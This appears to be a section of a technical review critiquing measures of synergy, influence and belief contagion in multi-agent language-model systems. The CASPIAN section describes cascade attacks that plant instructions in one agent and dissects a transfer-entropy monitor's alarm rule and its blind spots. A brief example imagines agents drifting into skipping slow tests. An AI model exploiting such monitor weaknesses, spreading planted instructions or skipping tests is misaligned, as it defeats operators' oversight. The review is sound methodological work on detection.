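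Riedl and Rosas interpret the higher $I_3$ as a move from chaos to stable collective behaviour. But a group stuck in a predictable swing between too high and too low is also stable, so a higher $I_3$ isn't necessarily a sign of good coordination. With a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, only about 10% of groups won, because most kept swinging between too high and too low. Yet 15.8% of the Llama groups had individually significant $I_3$, compared with 2% of the GPT-4.1 groups.

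The evidence about roles is stronger. Riedl used a regression model that needs no binning to test whether agents in a group differed consistently in how high they guessed or how quickly their guesses changed. More groups showed such differences with personas than without, and still more with the theory-of-mind prompt. The same ordering appeared in Llama 3.1 70B (68%, 77% and 86% of groups), Gemini 2.0 Flash (64%, 77% and 86%) and Qwen3 (89%, 94% and 97%). It didn't seem to matter which personas a group had.

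The synergy results replicated less evenly. With all groups combined, the practical criterion was significant for Llama 70B and Qwen3 but not for Gemini (p = 0.662). Qwen3 had by far the strongest pairwise synergy of these models, but its prompt also differed. Its agents tended to reason endlessly about the inconsistent feedback, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they noticed themselves re-evaluating it more than once. Agents that repeat their guesses score higher on pairwise synergy even when they are unconnected, so the added instruction could account for some of Qwen3's result.

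### Few significant groups, a tiny combined p-value

On the practical criterion, 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups were individually significant at the 0.05 level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. But the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and for each prompt.

The two figures can both be correct. Riedl combined the groups with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all the p-values:

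$$F = -2\sum_{g}\ln p_g$$

If there is no effect in any group, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and *F* averages twice the number of groups. *F* depends on every p-value, not just on the share below 0.05. If each of 200 groups had a p-value of 0.18, none would be significant alone, but *F* would be 686 instead of about 400, and the combined p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

The appendix suggests that something like this happened. In the raw data, three quarters of the groups exceeded the median of their own shuffled games by at least 0.105 bits. When Riedl used three bins, 5.8% of groups were significant and the combined p-value was again below 10⁻¹⁶. For Llama 8B, by contrast, a similar share of groups (3.3%) was significant but the combined p-value was 1, so most of the other groups must have had high p-values. Its agents moved their guesses together, and the practical criterion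 penalises that redundancy.

The combined result therefore means that most GPT-4.1 groups scored slightly higher than their shuffled versions, but the difference was too small to detect in any one short game. Most groups may have had weak synergy, or the comparison may have a small, systematic flaw. Fisher's method combines evidence across groups, so a flaw that recurs in every group adds up just as a real effect would. The drifting Q-learners in the previous section are an extreme example of such a flaw.

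Analysing fewer rounds weakened the evidence. With data up to round 15, the combined p-value rose to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. With ten rounds, only the result for the theory-of-mind groups remained significant (p = 0.028). Shorter series also have less power to detect an effect, so the weaker evidence doesn't show that the effect was false.

### Did synergy help groups win?

Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only, because slow groups leave longer records, which give synergy more time to develop and make it easier to detect. Comparing full records might therefore suggest that synergy causes failure. Groups that finished sooner dropped out of the analysis, so Riedl gave extra weight to remaining groups with similarly easy targets. This corrects for easy targets, but not for groups that won early because they coordinated well.

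Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their product did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of one raised the effect of the other on the odds of winning by about 27%. Riedl suggests that groups need a common aim as well as different contributions, as research on human teams has also found. This is plausible for this game, where agents must respond to the same feedback without all responding equally. But synergy and redundancy were not assigned at random, so some other feature of a group could have produced both the combination and the win.

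Riedl also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. The estimated effect of the theory-of-mind prompt through synergy was 0.034, with an interval from about zero to 0.07 (p = 0.053). Riedl calls this marginal in the main text but significant in the appendix. The estimate assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both synergy and success. It is also an estimate of improved performance through synergy, although the prompts didn't significantly change performance in the experiment.

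### Joint structure without a path

The experiment provides better evidence about coordination than about spread. The agents have no direct channel, so one can affect another only by changing the total enough to alter the feedback. That feedback carries at most one bit per round and reaches every agent at once. All ten agents also share a model and most of a prompt. The measures show that the agents' guesses fit together, but not whose guess affected whose.

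Synergy is also the wrong quantity for detecting a behaviour that spreads by copying. Agents that copy a habit end up behaving alike, which produces redundancy, as in the copy example. A shared prompt would also produce redundancy.

Riedl randomised the prompts, so differences between the three sets of groups are effects of the prompts. An experimenter could test whether the agents were responding to each other by forcing one agent's guess in a round where that changes the feedback, then recording what the others do next. An easier check, like the one with unconnected pairs in the previous section, would be to run the tests on artificial groups of agents from ten different games with the same target.

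### A stricter meaning for emergence

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to call a system's behaviour emergent only if the parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task. They argue that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for many things, including higher scores, interactions inside a network and productive human–AI teams, and so can't compare or properly dispute each other's claims.

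Their requirement would make such claims easier to check, because researchers would have to state the parts, the target and the time step. They also ask for a second redundancy measure, a description of the null model and what it destroys, and proof that the analysis gives the right answers on simple systems such as XOR and the copy. Riedl's experiment shows why these details matter, since changing the bins and the baseline changed which prompt appeared to produce synergy.

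Synergy is better understood as one kind of collective structure than as a test for all of it, because defining emergence as synergy excludes much of what people worry about in populations of agents. For example, a team of agents might drift into skipping its slow tests without anyone having specified this. If every agent simply copied another, the pattern could be entirely redundant, and it wouldn't count as emergent under this definition.

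Riedl and Rosas distinguish detecting synergy from locating it, identifying its causes, controlling it and predicting it, and they don't claim that decomposition alone reveals causes. They warn that synergy in observed data may differ from synergy under intervention. They also note that the full calculation becomes impractical with six or more sources, so studies of larger groups have to rely on pairs, triplets or summary scores.

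### Using a language model to estimate information in text

Counting works for high and low guesses, but agents that exchange sentences hardly ever repeat one exactly. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, avoid counting by letting a language model supply the probabilities. Their semantic transfer entropy compares how well the model predicts a speaker's words with and without access to what another speaker said earlier:

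$$\text{STE}_{X\to Y} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(y\mid y^-,x^-,z^-) - \log_2 p(y\mid y^-,z^-)\right]$$

Here *y* is the receiver's next message, and the minus signs mark earlier messages from the receiver, the source and everyone else. The model has already learned from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which, so a single conversation can be enough for an estimate. Goodall and colleagues remove the source by blocking the model's attention from the receiver's message to the source's messages, leaving the rest of the conversation in place.

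In 300 conversations where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the average was 1.70 bits per token (a word or piece of a word) from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. In recorded therapy sessions, the value from therapist to client was 1.62 when experts rated the session as low quality and 0.76 when they rated it as high quality, which fits the idea that good therapists in this tradition follow the client's lead. In artificial conversations, speakers prompted to be open to new information scored 0.52, and those prompted to be rigid scored 0.46.

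They also applied the decomposition to student essays to measure how much two premises reveal about the claim they support. Synergy averaged 0.32 bits per token and redundancy 0.63. A whole-minus-parts score for the same essays was −0.34 because redundancy was larger than synergy. This example from real text shows that a negative practical criterion does not rule out synergy.

The method avoids sampling bias, but its values depend on the model used, so values from different models aren't comparable. The main effects did appear with all three models that Goodall and colleagues tried. As with any transfer entropy, interpreting the result as influence also requires stationarity and no hidden common cause.

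Blocking a model's attention to the source's words shows how much those words helped the model predict the reply, but the person who replied might have ignored them. When the listener is itself a language model with available weights, an experimenter could block attention in that model and see how its reply changes. This would measure the effect of the messages on the agent that received them.

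## Monitoring cascades in working agent teams with transfer entropy

To stop a harmful behaviour from spreading, an operator has to notice it while the agents are still working. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for this purpose. After every turn, the monitor uses a form of conditional transfer entropy to estimate how strongly each agent's activity predicts every other agent's. It raises an alarm when the pattern of influence changes in a certain way, then names the agents that seem most responsible. It is meant for cascade attacks, in which somebody plants an instruction or false data with one agent and the effects spread to the others and grow.

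The monitor did well in its published tests, but these are better evidence that it detects attacks than that it detects spread. The alarm rule, as printed, is also much simpler than it looks.

### Four channels

CASPIAN sorts the log of a running team into four channels:

- Messages: what one agent writes to another.
- Memory: notes or files that one agent stores and another reads.
- Tools: calls to a tool, and the outputs that reach other agents.
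- Execution: how each agent runs, including its response time, the amount of text it generates and any errors.

Each entry becomes an event with a sender, a receiver, a channel and some content. A message to a group becomes one event per reader. The monitor also has a map of which agents can reach which, so it never reports a link between agents with no channel between them. The map doesn't rule out any links in a team where every agent can reach every other agent.

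The execution channel differs from the other three because it records symptoms, such as response time, that agents can't send to one another. Some of these symptoms have shared causes, such as a slow test server.

### Estimating transfer entropy from a few turns of text

For a sender *i*, a receiver *j* and one channel, the monitor estimates

$$a_{ij}(t) = I\big(u_i(t);\, v_j(t)\mid h_j(t-1)\big)$$

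where *u* is a short list of numbers that represents the sender's activity, *v* does the same for the receiver, and *h* is a running average of the receiver's earlier activity. For text, the numbers come from an embedding. The calculation has four steps:

1. Average the lists if the same two agents had several events on the channel in one turn.
2. Replace each number by a value based on its rank among those seen so far, so that extreme values don't dominate.
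3. Update a running table of covariances, which record how the numbers in *u*, *v* and *h* vary together.
4. Compute the conditional mutual information from this table as if the data were normally distributed, and set any negative result to zero.

If *u*, *v* and *h* were single numbers, the last step would be

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

where ρ is the correlation between sender and receiver that remains after removing what the receiver's history explains. A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.74 bits, and one of 0.3 gives 0.07 bits. The calculation needs no extra calls to a language model and added less than 1% to the running time in tests.

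Schreiber's transfer entropy relates the sender's past to the receiver's next step, but here *u* and *v* come from the same turn. The direction of a link therefore comes from the sender and receiver fields in the log, not from the order of events. Venkatesh and colleagues define *u* and *v* as two representations of the same event. They intend *v* to capture the receiver's response, but they don't specify how a later reply enters it. If the message itself contributes to both *u* and *v*, they will be related even when the receiver ignores the message. An agent that writes to everyone would then look influential even if nobody listened. Lowe and colleagues found the same confusion of signalling with listening.

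Short runs make the estimate less reliable. If each list has only four numbers, the covariance table has 78 separate entries, which is too many to estimate from ten turns, so the formula in step 4 fails. CASPIAN avoids this through shrinkage, which moves the table towards a simple default, but the result then depends partly on the amount of shrinkage. Even after 50 turns, unrelated lists of this length would score about 0.23 bits without shrinkage, because of the short-series bias described for the guessing game. Venkatesh and colleagues don't report the length of the lists, the amount of shrinkage or the number of turns in a run. A bias that affects attacked and harmless runs equally would not invalidate a comparison between them, but it would make a positive score for one link weak evidence of influence.

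### What "causal" means here

Venkatesh and colleagues call their estimates "causal influence", which they define as directed predictive dependence given the receiver's history. They state that the monitor doesn't use interventions while the agents run. Common-driver errors like those in the delayed copies therefore remain possible.

They argue that conditioning on the receiver's history reduces false influence from shared prompts and a common task. This is right for anything that stays constant, since the receiver's earlier behaviour already reflects it. But new information also arrives during a task. If two agents both read that a test has failed and turn to the same function, the sender's activity predicts the receiver's change in a way that the receiver's own history doesn't. The score can therefore rise even though neither agent influenced the other.

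Venkatesh and colleagues report neither a control with agents from separate runs of the same task nor a comparison with shuffled data.

*The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a baseline of isolated agents can change the conclusion. Liu sorts agents' outputs into categories, measures how far each agent's distribution is from uniform, and divides the average by the average for isolated agents. In a simulation, communicating agents that worked with images had a ratio of about 1.4, which looked like an effect of communication. But isolated agents that worked with images scored about 1.5, and both excesses disappeared when Liu switched off a module that disturbed image outputs. An early test with real language models gave a ratio of 3.3 from five repetitions. With at least 15 repetitions and the same persona for every agent, the ratio was about 1.0, so communication had no measurable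 effect.

### The influence matrix and its singular values

CASPIAN combines the four channels into a matrix *A*, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the estimated influence of agent *i* on agent *j*. It then divides each entry by the square root of its row total times its column total:

$$\tilde A(i,j) = \frac{A(i,j)}{\sqrt{r_i\,c_j+\varepsilon}}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The monitor computes the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two strongest separate patterns in the matrix. If one agent influences all the others and they influence no one, there is only one pattern and λ₂ is zero. The monitor tracks the ratio *R* = λ₂/λ₁ and the gap *g* = 1 − *R*.

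Venkatesh and colleagues interpret a shrinking gap as tighter coupling between agents. That reading doesn't always hold, as a team of four shows.

| Who influences whom | Ratio *R* | Gap *g* |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs, each agent influencing only its partner | 1 | 0 |
| The same pairs, with influence between pairs at half strength | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everyone influences everyone equally | 0.33 | 0.67 |
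| One agent influences the other three, with no other influence | 0 | 1 |

As influence begins to cross from one pair to the other, the gap grows. A habit could therefore start to spread through the whole team while the monitor showed looser coupling. In the theory of random walks, a small gap usually means that a network has poorly connected parts. A disturbance then persists, as Venkatesh and colleagues say, but it does so by staying within one part.

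The gap reportedly shrank by 59% after attacks through messages, 74% after attacks through tools and memory, and 85% after attacks that made agents act together. This may be a useful pattern in the data, but a shrinking gap alone doesn't show that anything spread.

The normalisation also hides the growth in influence that the monitor is supposed to detect. Apart from the effect of ε, doubling every influence in the team leaves the normalised matrix unchanged, and λ₁ is always 1. Algorithm 1, the step-by-step version of the method, normalises each channel before combining them, so λ₁ can change, but mainly with the number of active channels and how similar their patterns are.

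### What the alarm reduces to

The rule starts with a condition called Watch, which holds if, since the last turn, λ₁ + λ₂ has grown, the gap has shrunk and λ₁ has risen. An immediate alarm also requires a "weak link" condition and either a "phase shift" or activity across several channels. If these further tests fail, the monitor waits about 1/*g* turns. It then sounds the alarm if Watch held for at least half of those turns and a phase shift or cross-channel activity occurred.

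*Phase shift.* The condition compares the relative change in *R* with the fall in the gap:

$$\frac{|R_t-R_{t-1}|}{R_{t-1}+\varepsilon} > g_{t-1}-g_t$$

Since *g* is 1 − *R*, the right-hand side is the rise in *R*. The left-hand side is the same rise divided by a number below 1, so it is larger. If *R* goes from 0.4 to 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.25 and the right-hand side is 0.1. The condition therefore holds whenever the gap shrinks, which Watch already requires. It also holds whenever the gap grows, because the right-hand side is then negative.

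The monitor scores each path through the team by its weakest link, then compares the highest score with an average of all link strengths, weighted towards the stronger links. This is meant to avoid an alarm over one isolated strong link. But a single link counts as a path, so the best path scores at least as high as the strongest link, and therefore never below the average. For links of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best path scores at least 0.5, while the average is 0.38. In a team where every agent can reach every other agent directly, the rule allows only single-link paths.

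Both extra tests therefore pass whenever Watch holds, apart from effects the size of ε. Watch also contains a redundant part, because if λ₁ and λ₂/λ₁ both rise, their sum must rise. The alarm sounds on the first turn in which λ₁ rises and λ₂ rises by a larger proportion. Algorithm 1 applies the same tests in the same order, so the branch that waits for slower cascades never runs.

Venkatesh and colleagues report that fixing the waiting time at ten turns reduced the share of attacks detected within five turns from 74.3% to 65.4%, and that changing the threshold for cross-channel activity also changed this share. Neither setting affects the alarm under the rule printed in the paper, so either their program uses different conditions or those figures are wrong.

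A rule this simple would often go off by chance. If λ₁ and *R* fluctuated from turn to turn at random, independently and without any trend, the probability that both would rise together at least once in five turns would be 82%, which is higher than the 74.3% of attacks that CASPIAN detected in that time. Real values may fluctuate less freely. But Venkatesh and colleagues don't report how often the alarm sounded in harmless runs, and without that number the early-detection rate is little evidence that the rule detects attacks.

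### How well it separated attacks from harmless runs

The evaluation used 727 scenarios from two test collections, TAMAS and ACIArena. Of these, 558 contained an attack and 169 did not. Venkatesh and colleagues ran each scenario in four software frameworks for agent teams (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate), which gave 2,908 recorded runs, or traces. Most of the agents used the language model GPT-5.4.

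Their main measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These are the results for AutoGen:

| Method | AUROC | Attacks caught at 5% false positives | Attacks detected within 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, which checks single messages | 0.618 | 28.4% | 19.8% |
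| Language model that reads the whole run | 0.811 | 71.3% | not applicable |
| BlindGuard, which looks for anomalies in the network of messages | 0.815 | 64.5% | 52.1% |
| GUARDIAN, which also analyses the network | 0.818 | 63.2% | 49.8% |
| CASPIAN | 0.942 | 86.8% | 79.2% |

With five other language models, CASPIAN's AUROC on AutoGen ranged from 0.861 to 0.949, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.4.

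Only the last column uses the alarm, so the flaws in the alarm rule don't invalidate the AUROC. The first two columns use a score for each run, equal to the strongest evidence at any point in it, but Venkatesh and colleagues give no formula for this score. It is also available only after a run has ended. A longer run has more chances to reach a high maximum, so any difference in length between attacked and harmless runs would affect the comparison.

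The paper reports two different AUROCs for CASPIAN on LLM Debate in the same setting, 0.915 in the comparison with other methods and 0.875 in a later comparison of language models. The lower figure fits better with the six results for individual attack types in that framework, none of which exceeds 0.894. It would still put CASPIAN ahead of BlindGuard, which scored 0.802.

Much of the monitor's lead seems to come from using more of the log. With messages alone, its AUROC averaged over all frameworks fell from 0.906 to 0.806, about the same as the detectors that analyse the network of messages. Adding memory and tools raised it to 0.883, and execution data accounted for the remaining difference. Conditioning on the receiver's history also helped, since ordinary mutual information, which lacks this conditioning, reached only 0.797. Operators would therefore benefit from logging memory, tools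 and run-time behaviour as well as messages.

Differences between tasks could have inflated the score. ACIArena has 39 mathematics tasks with two attacks each and 30 programming tasks with six attacks each. Programming therefore makes up 70% of the attacked scenarios but 43% of the harmless ones, and a monitor that only distinguished programming from mathematics would have an AUROC of 0.63. However, the attacks that try to make agents disclose information have the same mix of tasks as the harmless scenarios. The monitor still scored between 0.872 and 0.918 on those attacks, so it must have detected something about the attacks themselves.

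The monitor may have detected something other than spread. These figures include failed attacks as attacks, although Venkatesh and colleagues found that those caused only a brief disturbance. An agent that receives a planted instruction may write differently, take longer or produce more errors, which could raise the score even if no other agent changes its behaviour. Comparing successful attacks with failed ones would better test whether the monitor detects spread. Venkatesh and colleagues plot average curves for the two groups, which separate after the attack, but don't report how well the score distinguishes successful from failed attacks in individual runs.

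Attacks are also much rarer in ordinary use than in the tests. If one run in a hundred were under attack, a detector that caught 86.8% of attacks with 5% false positives would be right in only about 15% of the runs it flagged. The 5% false-positive rate is also based on few cases, since each framework had 169 harmless runs and about eight of them would be wrongly flagged at that threshold.

### Naming the agents responsible

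After an alarm, CASPIAN selects three agents. The labels used to check these choices come from each attack's design and the logs, not from the influence matrix. The accuracies below are for successful attacks in AutoGen, CrewAI and LLM Debate.

| Role | How CASPIAN chooses | How the label is defined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Most outgoing influence when Watch first holds | Received the planted instruction or data | 73–86% |
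| Amplifier | Most outgoing influence relative to incoming | Its outputs were reused by the most agents | 69–81% |
| Bridge | Highest product of outgoing and incoming influence | First other agent to carry the content across a role, group or channel | 65–73% |

The origin label is the most trustworthy, because the experimenters chose where to plant the attack. Even so, the accuracy is hard to judge because Venkatesh and colleagues report neither team sizes nor a simple baseline. In a team of four, random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and if attacks usually enter through the agent that reads outside material, always naming that agent might do very well.

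Bridges are harder to identify because a busy coordinator also receives and sends a lot. The amplifier formula's weakness is that it favours agents that receive very little influence. An agent that receives 0.1 units and sends 2 scores 20, while one that receives 3 and sends 9 scores only 3. When several agents fit a label, any of them counts as a correct answer, which is fair but makes it easier to be right by chance.

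The reported accuracy for all three roles together ranges from 32.6% to 50.9% across six settings. In every setting, it is within 0.001 of the product of the three separate accuracies. For AutoGen on TAMAS, for example, 0.860 × 0.807 × 0.734 = 0.509. Measured frequencies would be unlikely to match this closely in all six settings, even if the errors were independent, so the joint accuracy appears to have been calculated by multiplying the separate accuracies rather than measured directly.

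Finding the exact step that caused a failure is a different task and seems to be harder. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports at most 36.2% accuracy on this task, using completed runs.

The amplifier and bridge labels describe the path that the planted content took, which the logs record quite well. But the logs aren't enough to tell whether the attack needed that path. Testing that would require a replay with the named bridge blocked.

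## One agent's response to controlled peer exposure

An experimenter can keep everything in one agent's context fixed except what it reads about its peers and see how its answer changes, rather than working out afterwards from a log why its behaviour changed. No shared prompt or common event can explain the difference, because the experimenter set the exposure. Interference isn't a problem either, because no other agents are running. The experimenter can also restart the model from the same state for every level of exposure, including none.

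The result is a dose-response curve, with the number of peers as the dose. If the response is the probability of taking up a behaviour or belief, the curve is an adoption kernel. The curve is causal evidence about one agent, but predicting what a population of such agents will do requires further assumptions.

### Counting peers in a prompt

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) measured adoption kernels for claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. They gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a persona, a claim such as "Tomorrow it will be 22°C in Boston", and a sentence stating that *k* of its 10 peers had accepted the claim and the others had not expressed a view. The model had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE, and they repeated this for every *k* from 0 to 10. A forecast suited the purpose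 because the model's stored knowledge can't confirm or refute it and there is no moral reason to favour either answer.

Instead of sampling many answers, they read the model's output scores. A language model scores every possible next token before it picks one. If ℓ_A is the score for the first token of ADOPT and ℓ_D the score for the first token of DECLINE, the probability of adoption is

$$p_{\text{adopt}}(k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_A-\ell_D)}}$$

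Equal scores give 0.5, and an ADOPT score that is higher by 2 gives 0.88. The calculation has no sampling error, but it leaves out every other word the model might have produced.

The kernel was S-shaped. The probability stayed low when there were few peers, rose steeply as their number grew, and then levelled off. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) had found a similar curve for agents that already held an opinion and then read that peers disagreed.

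The shape matters because it separates two kinds of spread. In simple contagion, a single contact can be enough, as with a cold. If each adopting peer independently persuades an agent with probability *q*, the kernel is

$$P(k) = 1-(1-q)^k$$

With *q* = 0.2, the first peer adds 20 percentage points, the second 16 and the third 13. In complex contagion, an agent needs reinforcement from several peers, so the first adds little and a later one adds much more. An S-shaped kernel is a sign of complex contagion.

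However, the experimenters had partly written this shape into the prompt. Their standard persona follows a threshold rule: it is a reasonable person who tends to accept a claim once enough trusted peers do, unless the claim is clearly false. The experiment shows that the model follows this rule gradually and that the number of peers it needs depends on the claim. It doesn't show that a model without the instruction would respond the same way. The same model behaved differently with other personas. A credulous agent adopted the claim after hearing of a single peer who accepted it, which is simple contagion, and hardened or sceptical agents never adopted it.

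### What moves the threshold

Banerjee and Moghaddas summarise each kernel by its threshold, the number of peers at which the probability of adoption reaches 50%. For a plausible claim, the threshold was 3 peers when the prompt described the peers as professional meteorologists and 9.4 when it described them as people known for spreading rumours. The threshold was also higher for less plausible claims. In Mistral-7B, a larger model, it was 2.1 peers for 22°C, 5.2 for 35°C and 9.9 for 45°C.

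Other text in the context also affected how much support a forecast needed. A forecast of 22°C needed more if the model had first read about a heat wave or a cold snap. Rewording one sentence about whether the meteorologists were usually right changed Mistral's threshold by up to 8.9 peers.

Banerjee and Moghaddas argue that plausibility, source and persona all act through one quantity, which is how well the claim fits what the model already believes. They measured thresholds for 27 combinations of the three. A single pattern (the first principal component) accounted for 98% of the variance, and the sum of the three separate effects accounted for 92%.

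The 98% can't distinguish one underlying quantity from three separate effects that add up, because the analysis first subtracted each claim's average threshold. If three unrelated mechanisms each added some number of peers to the threshold, the values left after the subtraction would be identical for every claim, and one pattern would account for all of the variance. Experimenters can still approximate the threshold for a new combination by adding the effects.

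### From one agent to thirty

Banerjee and Moghaddas then simulated a network of 30 agents, a few of which believed the claim at the start. At each step, the program calculated the share of an undecided agent's neighbours that believed the claim, converted this to a number out of ten, and looked up the model's probability of adopting the claim at that number.

The test for complex contagion compares two networks with an average of six neighbours per agent. In the clustered network, the agents form a ring and each is linked to the three nearest on either side, so an agent's neighbours are often linked to each other. In the other network, the links are random. An agent on the ring with three believers among its neighbours sees three out of six, which the program converts to 5 of 10. On the random network, three believers are more likely to have different neighbours, who each see one believer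 out of six, or about 2 of 10.

The claim reached a mean of 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones, over 100 runs of each. The outcomes overlapped a good deal. A randomly chosen clustered run had about a 69% chance of spreading further than a randomly chosen random one, counting ties as half. The difference also appeared with Mistral and with claims about commuting times:

| Model and claim | Clustered network | Random network | Hysteresis loop, plausible claim | Hysteresis loop, implausible claim |
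|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, temperature | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.067 | 0.252 |
| Mistral, temperature | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.000 | 0.248 |
| Qwen, commuting time | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.065 | 0.248 |

(The last two columns belong to a later experiment.)

*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) finds that clustering helps diffusion only when adoption is very unlikely without reinforcement and very likely with it, a combination it describes as rare in real diffusion. Banerjee and Moghaddas accept this and say their kernel meets both conditions. They also chose a claim, 36°C, close to the point where cascades begin to fail. A much more plausible claim would probably have reached nearly everyone on either network.

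Near that point, the distribution of outcomes had two peaks. For the same claim, some runs ended with most agents believing it and others with few, although only the random draws differed. So if a habit spreads in one team of agents and dies out in another, the difference may be due to chance. An operator who changed one team's prompt would need many runs of each team to learn whether the change mattered.

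Banerjee and Moghaddas describe the simulation as agent-driven because each decision uses a live call to the model. But the output scores are always the same for a given *k*, so a table of eleven probabilities would produce the same results. The simulated agents don't write or remember anything. The experiment shows what would happen if 30 agents followed the kernel, but doesn't test whether agents that talk to each other would follow it.

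The timing of decisions also affects the result. The program asks undecided agents again at each of 15 steps, even if none of their neighbours has changed. An agent with a 5% chance of adopting at each step has a 54% chance of having adopted by the end. Prolonged weak exposure can therefore have the same effect as strong exposure, although a real agent might remember that it had already declined.

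### A consensus that outlasts the pressure

To study whether agents would give up a belief, Banerjee and Moghaddas measured a second curve, the retention kernel. For this curve, the model reads that it currently believes the claim and that *k* of its 10 peers still accept it, then answers MAINTAIN or ABANDON. In the simulation, the experimenters gradually raised the share of agents who were permanent believers, or zealots, from zero to 40% and then lowered it again.

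The belief caught on only after the share of zealots had become substantial, but the population then stayed at full adoption even when that share was reduced to zero. This is hysteresis, meaning that the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions. The hysteresis loop in the table above is the area between the paths followed as the share of zealots rose and fell. It was largest for implausible claims because they needed the largest share of zealots to become established but were as secure as the others afterwards.

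After the zealots had gone, the ordinary agents kept up the pressure on one another, because each read that all ten of its peers still accepted the claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas conclude that a consensus is far harder to remove than to establish. This goes beyond their evidence, because they withdrew support for the belief but never tried to correct it, for instance by adding agents who insisted that it was false. Their threshold results suggest that a correction might work, since a single sentence about the weather made a big difference to what the model would accept. The prompts for the two kernels also use different wording for peers who don't endorse the claim, who "have not weighed in" in one and "have dropped it" in the other.

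Once a behaviour has reached every agent, mutual information and transfer entropy are zero, but the retention kernel can still measure how much an agent's present behaviour depends on its peers'. To measure this, an experimenter can ask one agent what it would do if its peers had stopped.

### A contagion coefficient without a direction

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, measures how agents respond to another agent's judgement of their work. Each of three agents has five reasoning strategies, such as working step by step or arguing by analogy, with a weight that determines how often it uses each one. In every round an agent writes two answers using strategies drawn by weight, and another agent picks the better answer. The first agent then raises the winning strategy's weight by 8%, lowers the losing one's by 4% and rescales all five so that they add up to 1. After 20 rounds, the contagion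 coefficient is

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{\text{after}} - w_{\text{before}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{before}}\rVert}$$

where *w* is the list of weights and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squares.

The formula counts movement in any direction. Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 0.2 on every strategy, and its evaluator ranks step-by-step answers highest and analogies lowest. If the agent ends with 0.3 on step-by-step answers and 0.175 on each of the others, the coefficient is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the 0.3 is on analogies instead, even though the agent has moved toward the strategy the evaluator ranks lowest.

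Liu ran a control in which a coin flip replaced the evaluator. The average coefficient was 0.134 with the coin flip and 0.202 with real evaluators, but each condition had only six pairs of agents, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). Liu also reports a coin-flip average of 0.169, higher than the 0.149 for real evaluators in a team of three different models (p = 0.589).

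Coin flips score so well because, under the update rule, 20 random verdicts move initially equal weights by about 0.15 on average. Liu concedes that the coefficient for a single pair can't be cleanly separated from this drift, and suggests subtracting the random average in future. That would correct the coefficient's size but wouldn't give it a direction. A better measure of spread would be how much closer the agent's weights move to the evaluator's.

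Liu also uses the coefficients to predict whether preferences will cascade through the whole team. Liu puts them in a matrix, with 1s on the diagonal for each agent's influence on itself, and predicts a cascade if the matrix's spectral radius is above 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows each time the matrix is applied to it. But the 1s on the diagonal already produce a radius of 1, and in a fully connected team any influence between agents raises it further. If each of three agents had a coefficient of only 0.01 on each of the others, the radius would be 1.02.

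Liu partly concedes this, calling the criterion nearly tautological for fully connected networks and recommending a version without the 1s. The radius then falls from 1.391 to 0.391 for three agents that share a model, and from 1.296 to 0.296 for the mixed team. Both new values are well below 1, the usual threshold for an epidemic. Yet Liu maintains that the division into cascading and non-cascading systems still holds.

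The paper's other defence is that the coin-flip matrix has a radius of only about 1.19, so real evaluators exceed noise when the matrix is taken as a whole. That radius is hard to reconcile with the coin-flip average of 0.169. Six coefficients near that average would give a radius of 1.34, which is higher than the mixed team's. The radius could be as low as 1.19 only if the coefficients were very uneven.

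Liu also ran the fully connected team once. The entropy of the agents' strategies fell by 0.014 to 0.026 nats from its maximum of 1.609, which Liu takes as confirmation of a cascade. But any change from equal weights lowers the entropy, and 20 coin flips would lower it by about 0.013 nats. The contrasting result, that preferences die out along a chain of agents, comes from multiplying three coefficients (0.254 × 0.113 × 0.191 = 0.0055). Three coefficients generated by coin flips would also have a tiny product, so the small product doesn't show that a preference was passed on and faded.

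### When one agent's response predicts the population

A kernel can predict a cascade very well if it records everything the agents respond to. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* asked a Mistral 7B agent whether it would share a political post supported by *m* of the *k* accounts it followed, 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*. It then used the answers to predict cascades among 1,000 agents on three kinds of network. The predictions closely matched full simulations with a language model at every node, including for the fraction of agents that had to share the post at the start to set off a large cascade.

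Predicting whether the agent would share a post required both the number of accounts that had shared it and the total number of accounts. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. In networks where a few agents had very many contacts, a kernel that averaged over the total number of accounts mispredicted the final proportion of agents that shared a post by an average of 0.17 to 0.38. The error disappeared when every agent had the same number of contacts.

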